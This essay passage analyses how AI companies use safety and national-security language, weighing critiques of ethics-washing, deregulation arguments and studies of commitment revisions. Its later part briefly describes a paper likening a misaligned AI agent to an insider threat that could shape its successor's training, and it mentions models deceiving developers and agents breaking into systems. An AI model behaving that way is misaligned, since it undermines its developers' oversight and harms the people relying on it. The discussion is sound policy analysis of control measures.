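Ethics-washing is the use of ethical language to improve a company's reputation without constraining what it does. Critics usually apply the term to companies that talk a lot about ethics, but Wilfley and colleagues extend it to talk about safety. They argue that companies prefer words such as "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" because they sound procedural, and avoid language about justice because it raises awkward political questions. On this view, OpenAI's hundreds of uses of "safe" in 2024 were already ethics-washing, and there is no reason to regret the later shift away from such language.

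In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", their term for borrowing terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from established engineering while discarding the standards behind them. They argue that developers use both the race with China and the fear of extinction to justify putting unreliable AI into military systems.

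They draw a comparison with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, thought experts should estimate risks and a democratic society should decide how much risk to accept. He proposed a specific, though debatable, upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. OpenAI's framework has no comparable limit, and the company decides which safeguards are sufficient.

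That criticism is fair, although it partly reflects how little anyone knows. Engineers could study how often valves and pumps failed, but nobody has comparable data on models that deceive their developers. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat talk of existential risk as a route to military adoption. Meta and Google pursued national security work in 2025 with little mention of extinction, and the employees who signed the July 2026 letter cited that risk as a reason to slow down.

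A company that stops talking about safety can no longer use the word to wash its reputation, but it can use "national security", "freedom" and "American leadership" to improve its reputation with some readers. These terms commit it to even less, since nobody has written down what a company must do to serve American leadership. OpenAI's claim that free use of copyrighted works was necessary to beat China is a better example of washing than most of its safety pages.

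Readers can detect washing in either vocabulary by looking for constraints and ignoring the talk. Wang and colleagues did this when they scored the White House commitments. They didn't count Senate testimony as sharing information with the government, because the companies hadn't initiated it and it wasn't ongoing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave no company more than a D for existential safety planning, whether or not the company still discussed the danger. One reviewer found that none had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for controlling human-level AI.

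Zhu's study tested this more directly by checking whether a reader of each company's own account of a revision would learn what had changed. By a strict standard, the accounts failed to identify 70 per cent of weakened commitments and 52 per cent of strengthened ones. If the only cause were carelessness by staff who each knew about part of the document, one would expect the two rates to be about equal. The difference suggests that companies are somewhat more forthcoming about changes that make them look good.

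Washing is a poor description of Anthropic's conduct. The company announced and explained its retreat, and it has published a marked-up copy of every revision to its scaling policy since version 2.2, so anyone can see each deleted word, including the promise to pause. The description fits even less well in May 2025, when Anthropic said little about safety in Washington but tightened its safeguards.

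### What security language loses and what it keeps

The main criticism of security language is that it leaves out misalignment. *Position* (2026), a paper about verifying developers' safety claims, points to the renamed institutes and to summits whose theme changed from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. *Position* accepts that each change had its own cause, but argues that together they moved public attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release.

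Anthropic's March 2025 submission shows how this happens to a single document. Jones (2025) reported in the Semafor article *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that the company wanted tighter export controls and national security testing. The summary was accurate, but Anthropic's brief request about keeping control of autonomous models was not prominent enough to make the headline or the opening.

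Security language also comes with an argument against safeguards. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows companies down a great deal, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He doubts all three. On the first, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, and asks why anyone would give up lasting protection for such a short-lived advantage.

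It's a good question, but the same figures can support the opposite policy. An official who thinks even a short lead is decisive will see a 2 per cent gap as a reason to hurry. Abiri's argument also applies only to people who cite national security to oppose oversight, but Anthropic cited national security to ask for testing.

Security language did, however, keep some work going under an administration that disliked safety language. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary in an archive of AI policies, lists interpretability (research into how models work internally), evaluations and biosecurity among the plan's priorities. The inclusion of interpretability is striking because researchers use it partly to look for hidden aims in models. The plan might have included these subjects even if companies and think tanks had asked for them as "safety". But CAISI kept its testing agreements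 and added new ones, so officials already had some access to the developers when AI agents began breaking into other systems in July 2026.

Loss of control may be easier to express in security terms than it looked in early 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns about developers handing over AI research to AI agents, and presents loss of control as a threat to national security. It compares a misaligned agent to an insider threat. Such an agent could influence the training of its successor, so that the next model had the same faults and was better able to act on them. Security agencies have long experience with insider threats, and the comparison suggests familiar measures, such as limiting models' access and monitoring them.

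One weakness of the comparison is that an agency that suspects an employee can usually find out who recruited them or what they wanted, whereas a model may have acquired its aims by accident in training. The remedy may then be to train the model differently or not to build it yet. Security officials readily accept monitoring, but they are harder to persuade to accept a delay, because the same security language is also used to warn them that a rival is about to catch up.
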